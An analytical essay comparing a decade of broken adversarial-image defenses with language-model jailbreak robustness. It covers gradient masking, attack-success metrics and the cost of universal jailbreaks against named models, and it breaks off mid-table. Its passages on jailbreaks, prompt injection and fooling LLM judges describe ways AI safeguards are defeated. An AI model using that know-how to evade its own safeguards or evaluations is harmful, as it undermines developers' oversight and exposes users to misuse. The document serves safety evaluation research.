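# What a decade of broken vision defenses predicts for language model jailbreak robustness

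## Adversarial examples, jailbreaks and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, usually slightly, to make a machine learning model get it wrong. In the best-known cases, the input is a photograph. A person sees no difference between the original and the altered copy, but an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, mislabels the copy. A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, to give help that its developer trained it to refuse or used filters to block.

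Researchers have worked on adversarial images since 2013 and have published many defenses. Most failed against attacks designed for them, and Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that most papers proposing a defense soon turn out to be incorrect. Language model defenses are newer, and the stakes are higher because developers want to withhold help with things like biological weapons and cyberattacks. Whether progress on these defenses will stall too depends partly on what one measures.

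### One picture and one request

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took photographs that AlexNet, a well-known classifier of the time, labeled correctly, and searched for the smallest change that would make AlexNet give each one a label they had chosen. In the examples they printed, that label was always "ostrich". The average change was about 0.0065 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, or less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

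Random noise has a much weaker effect. When the team added so much noise to handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, the network still classified about half correctly. Deliberate changes about one-sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero. The changes also transferred between models. In one pairing, a second network of a different size misclassified 20.3% of the digits altered to fool the first, even though the team hadn't used the second network to make the changes.

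Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, reached a similar result through computer security. Spammers had long been dodging filters, and according to *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, researchers knew before 2010 that linear classifiers, which add up weighted features, could be evaded. Biggio and colleagues developed a general attack that also worked on nonlinear models. They made a classifier misclassify a "3" as a "7", and they got malicious PDF files past detectors. A linear detector almost always missed a file after they added 5 to 10 keywords. Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade, mainly because the attack had no slope to follow, an early case of what others later called gradient masking.

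*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives a mild example for language models. The researchers asked GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic that spring, what tools are needed to cut down a stop sign. Both models refused, but they answered when the researchers sent the same question in an altered form. Wei and colleagues point out that the jailbreak draws out something the model can already do well, whereas the image attack in the ostrich example causes a mistake.

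### The image attack as an optimization problem

Write $x$ for the image as a list of pixel values, $y$ for its correct label and $\theta$ for the network's internal settings. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ is a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the correct label. Training lowers the loss by adjusting $\theta$. The attacker leaves $\theta$ alone and raises the loss by adjusting the picture:

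$$\max_{\|d\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+d, y)$$

The change is $d$, and the norm $\|d\|_\infty$ is the size of the largest change to any single pixel value. A budget of $\epsilon$ means that no value may change by more than $\epsilon$. A common choice is 8/255, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Some researchers use other norms, such as one that limits the total change, but the logic is the same.

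In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used simple arithmetic to explain how tiny changes to an image can have a large effect on a model's output. Suppose a model multiplies each of $n$ pixel values by a weight and adds up the products. If an attacker shifts every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum rises by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. For example, a color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so with $\epsilon = 0.031$ and $m = 0.1$, the sum rises by about 9.5. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel, and would typically move the sum by about 0.17. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that deep networks behave linearly enough for this reasoning to apply, and built a one-step attack on the idea. The attack changed the label that the image classifier GoogLeNet gave to a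 photograph, using a change no larger than the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

Projected gradient descent, the standard attack, repeats that one step many times. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used, the update is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

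and it runs like this:

1. Start at a random point inside the allowed range around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss, which gives, for each pixel value, the direction that makes the loss larger.
3. Move every value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in that direction, ignoring how steep the slope is.
4. Pull any value that has left the allowed range back to its edge. This is the projection, $\Pi$.
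5. Go back to step 2 until the steps run out, then perhaps start again from another random point.

Suppose one pixel value is 100 out of 255, with $\epsilon = 8$ and $\alpha = 2$. The attack may use anything from 92 to 108. If it starts at 103 and the gradient keeps pointing up, the value goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts to 108. (The word "descent" survives because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative.)

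Mądry and colleagues had a decent reason to trust this attack. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is evidence that other gradient-following attacks won't do much better. They acknowledged that it doesn't rule out an image with a much higher loss somewhere in the allowed range.

On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten categories, a network that they had trained on such attacks classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of projected gradient descent, and 45.8% against twenty steps. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried, so here it is 45.8%. The true figure can only be the same or lower. When testers use several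 attacks, they should count an image as safe only if every attack fails on it. If two attacks each fool the model on 30 of 100 images, with no overlap, robust accuracy is 40%, not 70%.

### What the attacker knows

These numbers can't be interpreted without a threat model, which states what attackers want, what they know, what they can change and what resources they can use. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, gave an example of a testable claim, that a defense keeps 90% accuracy against an attacker who has full access and can change each pixel value by at most 0.031. An attack that exceeds the 0.031 limit may be interesting, but it doesn't refute the claim.

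An attacker with full, or white-box, access has the model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. Language model studies often divide black-box access further. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who see the model's scores for each possible next word or word fragment from those who see only the finished text. Most people who use a commercial chatbot see only the text. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access.

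Some of these studies test both jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to break the developer's rules, whereas in a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material the model will read, such as an email, to make it act against the user's interests.

Hiding the model protects it less than one might expect. Biggio and colleagues hid the trained PDF detector and its training data from their attacker, who knew only the type of classifier, which file features it used, and its verdicts on 100 sample files. The attacker trained a substitute on those verdicts, and attacks built against it got files past the real detector only slightly less often than attacks made with full knowledge. The gap was wider for the CIFAR-10 network, whose accuracy was 64.2% under attacks made on a separately trained copy and 50.0% under the same seven-step attack made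 on the network itself.

Security tests go further and assume that the attacker also knows the defense. This is Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which dates to an 1883 text and holds that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except a key is public. Carlini and colleagues let a defender keep a secret only if it is easy to replace after a leak and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. Fresh random numbers meet both conditions, but a filter's design meets neither, because the defender can't replace it quickly and people who query it will learn how it behaves.

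An attacker needs only one method that works, but a defender has to show that no method does, which testing a sample of ordinary inputs cannot do. Carlini and colleagues note that if a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of catching the failure. An adversary who understands the system searches for that input deliberately instead of testing at random.

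Attacks used to test a defense can be static or adaptive. A static attack, such as a list of old jailbreaks, is fixed in advance and reused against any defense. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against the particular defense being tested. Static tests are easy to run and repeat, but they favor the defender because the attacks predate the defense. The difference still shows in current models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) covers four families of automated attack on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, across 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed schemes for disguising a request had almost stopped working, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adjust to the model's replies.

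### Counting successes on language models

Success is easy to define for attacks on image classifiers. The change to the image must stay within a limit, and the classifier must get the label wrong. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains why jailbreaks have neither a limit on the change nor a label to check. Pixel changes are limited because swapping a cat photo for a dog photo isn't an interesting attack. A language model should never give dangerous help, whatever the input, so there is no natural limit $\epsilon$ and the attacker may write anything.

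Jailbreak success is also harder to judge. Wei and colleagues sorted replies into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases, but did not score whether answers were correct. Later studies mostly use another language model as the judge. That judge may count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success, or the attack may fool it as well as the target model. Rando and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a developer builds the judge into the defense and blocks whatever it flags, so the defense would get a perfect safety score by construction.

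The attack success rate, the usual measure for language models, can be a share of attempts or a share of harmful requests, so readers need to know which is being reported. If each attempt works 5% of the time and an attacker makes 20 independent attempts at a request, the probability that at least one works is 64%. Both 5% and 64% are correct attack success rates for the same model.

People who worry about serious misuse care most about universal jailbreaks, single attacks that work on most harmful requests in a domain. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Davies compares one to a recipe that keeps producing accurate harmful help across the many exchanges a real project would need. Studies define "universal" differently. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds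 on more than 75% of requests in at least one domain. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) looks for attacks that work across a range of requests and yield answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

### Two things that could level off

A plateau is a period in which large added effort produces only small gains while the level stays short of what is needed. For jailbreaks, the level could be the share of attacks a model resists, which is the counterpart of robust accuracy, or the amount of money, queries or expert hours needed to find a working jailbreak.

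In an invented example, a developer puts out three releases, and testers try to break each one on the same 100 harmful requests. They call a jailbreak universal if it works on more than 75 of them.

| | Release A | Release B | Release C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests resisted, attacker spends 50,000 dollars | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Requests resisted, attacker spends 500 dollars | 5 | 60 | 98 |
| Cost to find a universal jailbreak | 100 dollars | 2,000 dollars | 20,000 dollars |

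Results against the rich attacker show no improvement, even though the price of a universal jailbreak has risen two-hundredfold. A tester with 500 dollars would report steady progress toward a solved problem, which is also misleading. Robustness against the rich attacker can also improve while jailbreaks stay cheap. A developer might harden one topic so well that the model resists 20 of 100 requests instead of 5, whatever the attacker spends, while a 100-dollar jailbreak still works on the other 80.

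Something close to the move from A to C has already happened. The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. On biological misuse, though, an expert needed 10 minutes to break one leading system and more than 7 hours to break another released six months later. The number of systems that held stayed at zero, while the time needed to break one rose about fortyfold between these two. That ratio probably overstates the improvement a little, because the 10-minute break used a publicly known weakness and the 7-hour one required a new attack. If the inventor of the new attack published it, the next person might need only minutes, at least until the developer patched it. Davies calls time to attack a "pretty rough metric", and says one model took his team about 5 hours to break on biology but some 10 minutes on other harmful topics.

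Researchers disagree about whether a defense should get credit for being harder to break. Athalye and colleagues wrote that if attacking one defense takes a second and attacking another takes ten, robustness "has not increased". Nasr and colleagues likewise ask whether a defense can be broken, not how hard it is, and would not call a defense secure if a cluster of graphics processors can beat it in a day. This seems right for image classifiers, since nine extra seconds would not deter an attacker. It is less obviously right for a hosted chatbot, where the attacker may be an amateur and skilled human time is scarce. Timm and colleagues rank models by the cost of breaking them for roughly this reason. They estimate that a universal jailbreak costs about 58 dollars for xAI's Grok 4.5. They found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*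 (2026), which announced their results, gives more than 14,000 dollars as the likely cost of finding one by the same method, if one exists. These figures are for one toolkit, and an expert with better ideas could spend less.

Anyone forecasting jailbreak robustness therefore has to specify whether they are predicting if testers can break a system or how many hours it will take them. Testers could keep breaking every system for another ten years while the hours they need keep rising. If those hours stopped rising, a patient amateur would have a much better chance of succeeding.

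## What happened when published vision defenses were attacked again

Vision researchers have spent years trying to break each other's published defenses. They usually get a defense's code or rebuild it, keep the original paper's limit on pixel changes, write a better attack, and report how much robustness is left. The re-evaluations below run from 2016 to 2024 and together cover enough defenses to give a rough failure rate.

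### Defensive distillation

Papernot and colleagues introduced defensive distillation in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). A classifier's last step turns its raw scores into probabilities. In this defense, the developer divides the scores by a number called the temperature during training, which makes the probabilities less extreme. A first network trained this way then labels the training images for a second network of the same size. A label might be 80% seven and 20% one, instead of just "seven". The developer resets the temperature to 1 when the second network goes into use.

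In the reported results, defensive distillation cut attack success from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defense also stopped the one-step attack from Goodfellow and colleagues.

That same month, Carlini and Wagner broke defensive distillation (*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, 2016). Distillation had made the network's raw scores so large that existing attacks stalled. They scaled the scores back down and made two other small changes to a standard attack. The modified attack made the network assign the label they wanted to 96.4% of digits, while changing 4.7% of the pixels on average.

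Their longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), introduced attacks that worked every time on both benchmarks. With an older attack, raising the temperature from 1 to 100 had seemed to cut attack success on digits from 91% to 0.5%. With the new attack, temperature had no visible effect on how large a change the attacker needed (the correlation was −0.05). Distillation did increase the average change needed on CIFAR-10 from 0.33 to 0.60 (measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes), but the attack still never failed. Carlini and Wagner also fooled the distilled network without using its gradients. They altered digits until an ordinary network misread them with high confidence, and the distilled network misread them too.

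### Ten ways to detect an altered image

By 2017 some researchers had switched from trying to classify altered images correctly to trying to detect and reject them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked all ten methods proposed in the first seven papers on detection. Seven of the methods had no public code, so Carlini and Wagner rebuilt them.

Their attack looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier and gets past the detector. Such an attack nearly always succeeds eventually, so the useful measure of a defense is how much larger it makes that change. On an undefended digit classifier, the average change was 2.05 on the same scale as above.

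One method retrained the classifier with an extra category for altered images. It caught 98.5% of altered digits when the attacker didn't know about it. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the retrained network directly, they succeeded every time, and the average change to the image rose only to 2.26. A similar detector, which takes the network's internal layers as input, had caught 99% of simple attacks on CIFAR-10. Against a stronger attack that was also not designed to evade the detector, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of normal images.

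Another method relied on a real statistical difference between normal and altered digits, but the difference came from the dataset. MNIST digits sit on a black border, where attacks tend to leave faint gray marks. CIFAR-10 photographs have no such border, and the difference disappeared there. A third method tested whether a whole batch of images came from the same source as normal ones. It failed to flag altered CIFAR-10 images even in a batch of 10,000.

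The best of the ten detectors, and the only one Carlini and Wagner called "not completely broken", used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. The detector runs the network repeatedly, 30 times in these tests, and rejects an image if the answers vary too much. It still caught 60% of the altered images from the first attack they designed for it. They then rewrote the attack to fool many random versions of the network at once, and it succeeded 98% of the time. The necessary change to CIFAR-10 images grew about fivefold, but a person still couldn't see it.

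They concluded that five of the methods added no robustness against an attacker with full knowledge, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. On CIFAR-10, the attacker could get past every method with invisible changes.

### Nine defenses from one conference

Athalye and colleagues tested every defense accepted at ICLR 2018, one of the main machine learning conferences, that claimed to resist an attacker with full access and didn't come with a mathematical proof. They broke six of the nine completely and one partially, staying within the limits that the original papers had set. Because they tested every defense that met these criteria, their results partly answer the objection that detectors were an unusually weak group.

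The new attacks relied mainly on two techniques. Some defenses contain a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding. For these, the attack runs the image through the real step but calculates the gradient using a smooth approximation of it. Other defenses make random choices each time they process an image. For these, the attack averages the gradient over many random draws, so that the final change to the image works whichever random choices are made.

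The drops were large:

- A set of image transformations, including one that rebuilds a picture from patches of clean pictures, had kept over 60% accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark of larger photographs in 1,000 categories. Accuracy fell to 0%.
- Randomly resizing and padding each image had kept 32.8% on ImageNet under the strongest attack its inventors tried. They had dismissed a stronger attack, over more of the random choices, as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran one and accuracy fell to 0%.
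- PixelDefend, which uses an image-generating model to nudge each input toward a more typical picture, fell from 46% to 9% on CIFAR-10.
- Thermometer encoding, which rewrites each pixel value as a string of ones and zeros, fell from 50% to 0% on CIFAR-10.

A defense that randomly switches off units in each layer also fell to 0% accuracy, and a detector based on the distance from an image to its neighbors fell to 5%. Its inventors said they hadn't meant it as a defense, so its failure should perhaps count for less. The partly broken defense was Defense-GAN, which replaces each digit with the closest one a generative model can produce. The attack worked on 45% of digits.

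Both surviving defenses used adversarial training, which trains a network on attacks generated during training. The network from Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, in line with their claim. Cascade adversarial training also matched its claim, but that claim was only 16%, with pixel changes limited to 0.015 instead of 0.031. Mądry and colleagues' method keeps over 70% at that smaller limit. A defense can pass re-evaluation simply because its inventors tested it properly and reported a poor result.

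### Thirteen defenses whose inventors had tried harder

Almost none of the defenses re-evaluated in 2017 had originally been tested against an attack designed for them, but by 2020 researchers were testing nearly all new defenses of their own this way. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) asked whether these better-tested defenses were robust. They chose thirteen defenses from leading conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) to illustrate different ideas, skipping any they expected to fail in the same way as one already chosen. They then wrote a separate attack for each.

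All thirteen defenses turned out weaker than claimed. Twelve of the teams that built them checked the results and agreed, and the other didn't reply. Six of the defenses allow a direct comparison of accuracy on CIFAR-10. The limit on pixel changes is about 0.031, except for the diverse ensemble, where it is 0.01.

| Defense | How it works | Accuracy under the original attacks | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
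| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | Keeps only the strongest signals in each layer | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | Combines many two-way classifiers | 57% | under 5% |
| Diverse ensemble | Trains several networks to differ in their wrong answers | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup inference | Blends each image with others before classifying it | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net | Deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image | 35% | 15% |
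| ME-Net, with adversarial training | As above | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, detectors only | Trains one detector per category | 55% | 37% |

Most of the other seven defenses did no better. A detector called "The Odds are Odd" had caught 71.4% of attacks but caught none when it was attacked again. Another detector, which adds noise to an image and counts how many steps an attack on it would take, missed every attack, and accuracy fell to 0%. A classifier built from generative models failed on every attacked CIFAR-10 image. Accuracy fell below 0.5% with a new training loss and to 1.5% with a vote among low-precision networks.

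One defense compresses images before classifying them. Its paper reported over 75% accuracy on digits after an attacker changed 55 pixels. That should have looked odd, because changing 25 pixels can be enough to make a person read a different digit. The new attack needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as for a network with no defense. The last of the thirteen defenses protects speech recognition. It raised the size of the change an attacker needs to make from 41 to 46 units, on a scale of 65,536.

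The defenses counted as broken here had quite different results. Mixup inference kept 43.9% accuracy under attack, but almost all of that came from the underlying network, which already used a form of adversarial training and had 42.5% without the defense. ME-Net did add some robustness. Tramèr and colleagues couldn't push the accuracy of its underlying network below 10%, even though that network had never trained on attacks, and they thought the idea of training on reconstructed images had some merit. They had initially expected asymmetrical adversarial training to withstand their attacks. It kept a good part of its robustness, but less than ordinary adversarial training provides.

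### A standard attack for everyone

Writing a new attack for each defense takes expert time. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a test meant for anyone to run without tuning. It combines four attacks. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size, each with a different loss. The third looks for the smallest change that causes a mistake. The fourth searches at random using only the model's output scores, so it can still run when gradients are missing.

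Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on models from 35 papers. Of 49 models with no random component, 48 had lower accuracy than published, and the other differed from its published figure by 0.03 percentage points. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. In nine tests on models that use randomness, accuracy was lower than published every time, and by more than 10 points in seven.

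The losses fell into two groups. Of the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at the usual limit of 8/255, 16 lost less than 6 points and the other 9 lost between 11.5 and 40. It looks as though some papers had slightly overestimated robustness while others had serious flaws.

The bad cases also distorted the rankings. Four of the five highest published figures in that group, ranging from 58.6% to 68.7%, fell to between 27% and 37%, below the 44% that Mądry and colleagues' older network scored on the same test. The fifth, at 62.5%, lost only 3 points and finished first. Someone choosing a defense by its published robustness in 2020 would therefore most likely have picked one worse than the 2017 method.

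Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as a minimum test. It reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained k-winners-take-all network to 18.5%, while a custom attack by Tramèr and colleagues reduced it to 0.16%. The two studies shared four defenses, and on two of them AutoAttack succeeded only partly while the custom attacks succeeded completely. But AutoAttack was stronger against ME-Net with adversarial training, reducing accuracy to 26.3%, compared with 32% for the custom attack.

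### Two cases from 2024

Two cases from 2024 suggest that bad claims didn't disappear once a good free test existed, though they may have become rare.

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a top security conference, accepted a defense called Sabre for 2024. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) found a bug in the developers' test code, and correcting one line reduced Sabre's robust accuracy to 0%. The developers responded by adding a component that their paper hadn't described. Carlini found a second bug, changed one more line, and brought robust accuracy below that of the baseline. The developers changed the defense again, and he returned robust accuracy to 0% by disabling one line during the attack. They then undid many of the changes and added new components, and he broke the defense again by putting a minus sign in front of one of the attack's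 settings.

"Ensemble everything everywhere" was a more convincing defense. Its score on AutoAttack was high but plausible, and large image changes made to fool it looked meaningful to people, which researchers had previously seen in models that really were robust. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found gradient masking and robustness well below the original claim. It compares the defense with ME-Net, which had also produced meaningful-looking changes and turned out to have low robustness. So by 2024, a defense could pass the standard automatic test and produce meaningful-looking changes but still fail against an attacker who studied it closely.

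### What the survivors had in common

Nearly every defense that held up used adversarial training. Both ICLR survivors did, and Croce and Hein found that the most robust models in their sample were variations or fine-tuned versions of it. The main exception is a small group of defenses that come with proofs. The most robust MNIST model Croce and Hein tested was trained to have a provable guarantee. The proof covered 93.32% of test digits, and the model's accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so a better attack could lower that accuracy by at most 0.64 percentage points.

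Additions to adversarial training often made it worse. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training was reported to keep 80% accuracy under attack, but it kept only 30% when attacked again, while adversarial training alone kept about 50%. Adding k-winners-take-all to a method that normally keeps over 40% reduced its accuracy to almost zero. The attacks used in training probably couldn't find the new system's weak points, so the network never learned to resist attacks on them. Combining PixelDefend with adversarial training gave the same robustness as adversarial training alone.

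### How often do claims fail?

Excluding AutoAttack, the re-evaluations above cover 35 distinct defenses. The table counts failures under two definitions. Under the looser one, a defense fails if its original claim doesn't hold. Under the stricter one, it fails only if the new attack leaves it with little or no advantage over a comparable undefended model.

| Re-evaluation | Defenses | Claim failed | Little or no advantage left |
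|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation, 2016 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Detectors, 2017 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| ICLR 2018 | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| Thirteen defenses, 2020 | 13 | 13 | 11 |
| Sabre, 2024 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ensemble everything everywhere, 2024 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 35 | 33 | 27 |

That gives a failure rate of 94% on the looser definition and 77% on the stricter one. Some of the classifications under the stricter definition are debatable. For example, the table counts the three detectors that helped a little as failures, but not "Ensemble everything everywhere", because the re-evaluation disputes only that its robustness is high.

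The bigger problem is how these defenses got into the sample. Someone who attacks a single defense and fails has little to publish, so the three single-defense cases in the table are almost no evidence of the failure rate. Removing them barely changes it, since 30 of the remaining 32 claims failed. But Tramèr and colleagues also chose their targets by hand. They reported on every defense they initially selected, including the one they expected to hold, which rules out the worst kind of cherry-picking. Still, they wanted a variety of new ideas, so they would probably have passed over the many small refinements of adversarial training, which tend to hold up.

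The ICLR sample is the cleanest because it includes every defense that met a fixed rule. Seven of the nine defenses (78%) failed. With so few defenses, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 45% to 94%. The rule excluded two defenses with proofs. Counting those as survivors would lower the failure rate to 7 of 11, or 64%.

AutoAttack's sample is larger, and its results differ from those above. Counting any drop below the published figure as a failure, 57 of 58 tests failed, but only 20 (34%) failed by more than 10 points. These are tests of models, not of separate defenses, and some papers contributed several. Adding them to the 35 defenses above would also count some defenses twice, including k-winners-take-all and ME-Net. Many of the models used adversarial training, and nobody tuned the attack to any of them, so 34% probably understates the failure rate for a new kind of defense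 facing a determined expert.

Other biases work in the opposite direction. All of the ICLR defenses and all thirteen from 2020 had passed peer review at leading conferences, and defenses that didn't were presumably worse. Some researchers never answered Croce and Hein's requests for models or code. And a defense that survives one re-evaluation may still fail the next.

The type of defense seems to predict whether a claim will hold up better than any overall average does. In the three studies that covered several defenses, every claim failed except those of the two ICLR entries built on adversarial training. If a new vision defense relies on neither adversarial training nor a proof, a reasonable estimate is a 90% chance that a skilled attacker will show that its claim is badly overstated. A straightforward variation on adversarial training is more likely to lose a few points.

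## How a weak vision defense could look strong

Most of the broken defenses had passed their inventors' own tests. The inventors ran an attack, saw it fail, and concluded that the model was robust. But a failed attack may have missed an adversarial example within the allowed limit. A common cause is gradient masking, in which a defense hides the gradients that attacks follow but leaves the weakness in place.

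*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) introduced the term "gradient masking" for methods that build a model without useful gradients, and showed that an attacker can get those gradients from another model. The researchers trained a substitute network on a defended digit classifier's answers, used it to compute changes to images of digits, and tried the altered images on the original classifier. In one test, a one-step attack succeeded 71% of the time when computed on the substitute, but only 43% when computed directly on the defended classifier.

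### Three ways to lose the gradient

Seven of the nine ICLR 2018 defenses relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking that follows from a defense's design. They describe three forms:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, either because the defense contains a step with no usable slope, such as rounding, or because the computer's arithmetic breaks down.
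- Stochastic gradients change from one run to the next because the defense makes random choices.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients shrink to almost nothing or grow enormously because the defense passes the image through a very long chain of calculations.

Limited numerical precision can unintentionally make gradients zero. A classifier uses exponentials to turn raw scores into probabilities. If the correct label leads by 200 points, the probability of the other label is about $10^{-87}$, which is so small that an ordinary 32-bit number stores it as zero. The gradient of the usual loss then becomes zero too. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) traces zero gradients in ballot-reading networks to this kind of numerical problem, and defensive distillation had much the same effect.

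### A worked example with rounding

Suppose a picture has a single pixel, whose value $x$ lies between 0 and 1. The defense rounds $x$ to the nearest tenth, $R(x)$, and passes the result to the classifier. The classifier computes $s = 0.55 - R(x)$ and labels the picture "cat" if $s$ is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The picture shows a cat, $x$ is 0.52, and the attacker may change it by at most 0.04, to any value from 0.48 to 0.56. The attacker wants to raise the loss, $L = R(x) - 0.55$.

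At 0.52 the rounded value is 0.5, so $s = 0.05$ and the answer is "cat". If the attacker nudges $x$ to 0.521 or 0.519, the rounded value is still 0.5 and the loss doesn't change. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{dL}{dx} = \frac{dL}{dR}\cdot\frac{dR}{dx} = 1 \cdot 0 = 0$$

Projected gradient descent moves in the direction of the gradient's sign. The gradient here is zero, so an attack that starts at 0.52 will still be at 0.52 after a thousand steps. A tester would report that the defense held, but the model still makes an error at 0.56, where the rounded value is 0.6, $s$ is −0.05, and the answer is "dog".

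The attacker can get around this by replacing the rounding step with a smooth function when calculating the gradient. Since $R(x)$ is always close to $x$, the attacker treats its slope as 1, the slope of $x$. The gradient is then 1 instead of 0. With a step size of 0.02, the attack goes from 0.52 to 0.54 to 0.56, and the classifier fails. The picture still passes through the real rounding every time, and only the slope is approximate. Athalye and colleagues named this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA.

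(The one-pixel picture is too easy in one respect. Projected gradient descent normally starts from a random point, and one start in eight would land above 0.55 by luck. With thousands of pixels, random shifts mostly cancel, so luck is much less help.)

The third version of Sabre, the defense that Carlini broke repeatedly in 2024, had the same flaw on a larger scale. It rounded its inputs to eight levels, which made the gradient exactly zero, and it seemed to keep 90% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Carlini broke it by disabling the line of code that did the rounding, and he restored that line for the final test.

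Rounding can force an attacker to make larger changes to an image. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked a defense that rounds CIFAR-10 images to eight levels per color. They searched on a copy of the network without the rounding, and checked along the way whether each candidate still fooled the network once rounded. Rounding raised the average change they needed from 0.214 to 0.945, on the scale that Carlini and Wagner used. But they succeeded on every image, and a person still couldn't see the changes.

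The stand-in has to be a good one. A defense based on JPEG compression was originally tested by attacking the network without the compression step, because gradients couldn't get through it, in the hope that the changes would carry over. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) re-tested that approach and found 74% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 1% with a stand-in for the compression and an attack that pushed harder for a confident mistake. The second version of Sabre came with its own smooth substitute for rounding, but a bug made the substitute's slope point the wrong way almost everywhere, so the attack moved away from adversarial examples.

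Developers also round the numbers in a network so that it fits on phones and other devices. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026), a survey of language models on such devices, warns that rounding gives the same false sense of security. An attacker can develop an attack on an unrounded copy and then use it on the rounded model.

### Averaging over randomness

Suppose a defense transforms each image at random before classifying it. For one pixel, the slope is +3 half the time and −2 the other half. The average slope is +0.5, so raising the pixel's value helps the attacker on average, but a single run gives the wrong direction half the time. Averaging 100 runs gives the right direction about 97% of the time.

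This works because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[f(t(x))\right] = \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\nabla_x f(t(x))\right]$$

Here $t$ is the random transformation and $f$ is the classifier. The attacker needs to know how the defense picks a transformation, but not which one it will pick. The technique is called Expectation over Transformation (EOT).

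Averaging gradients doesn't have to take much computation. For the ICLR defense that randomly switches off units in each layer, Athalye and colleagues needed only 10 runs per step. Even when they counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image 10 times out of 10, accuracy was below 10%. The defense's inventors had tested it with a single step along a single random gradient.

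"Ensemble everything everywhere", the 2024 defense that did well on AutoAttack, had both kinds of problem. It makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, reads a prediction from several layers of the network, and combines the predictions with a rule meant to ignore outliers. The rule masked the gradient, and so did the noise. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* breaks down how much each improvement to the attack contributed, on 100 CIFAR-10 images with the usual limit of 8/255:

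| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% |
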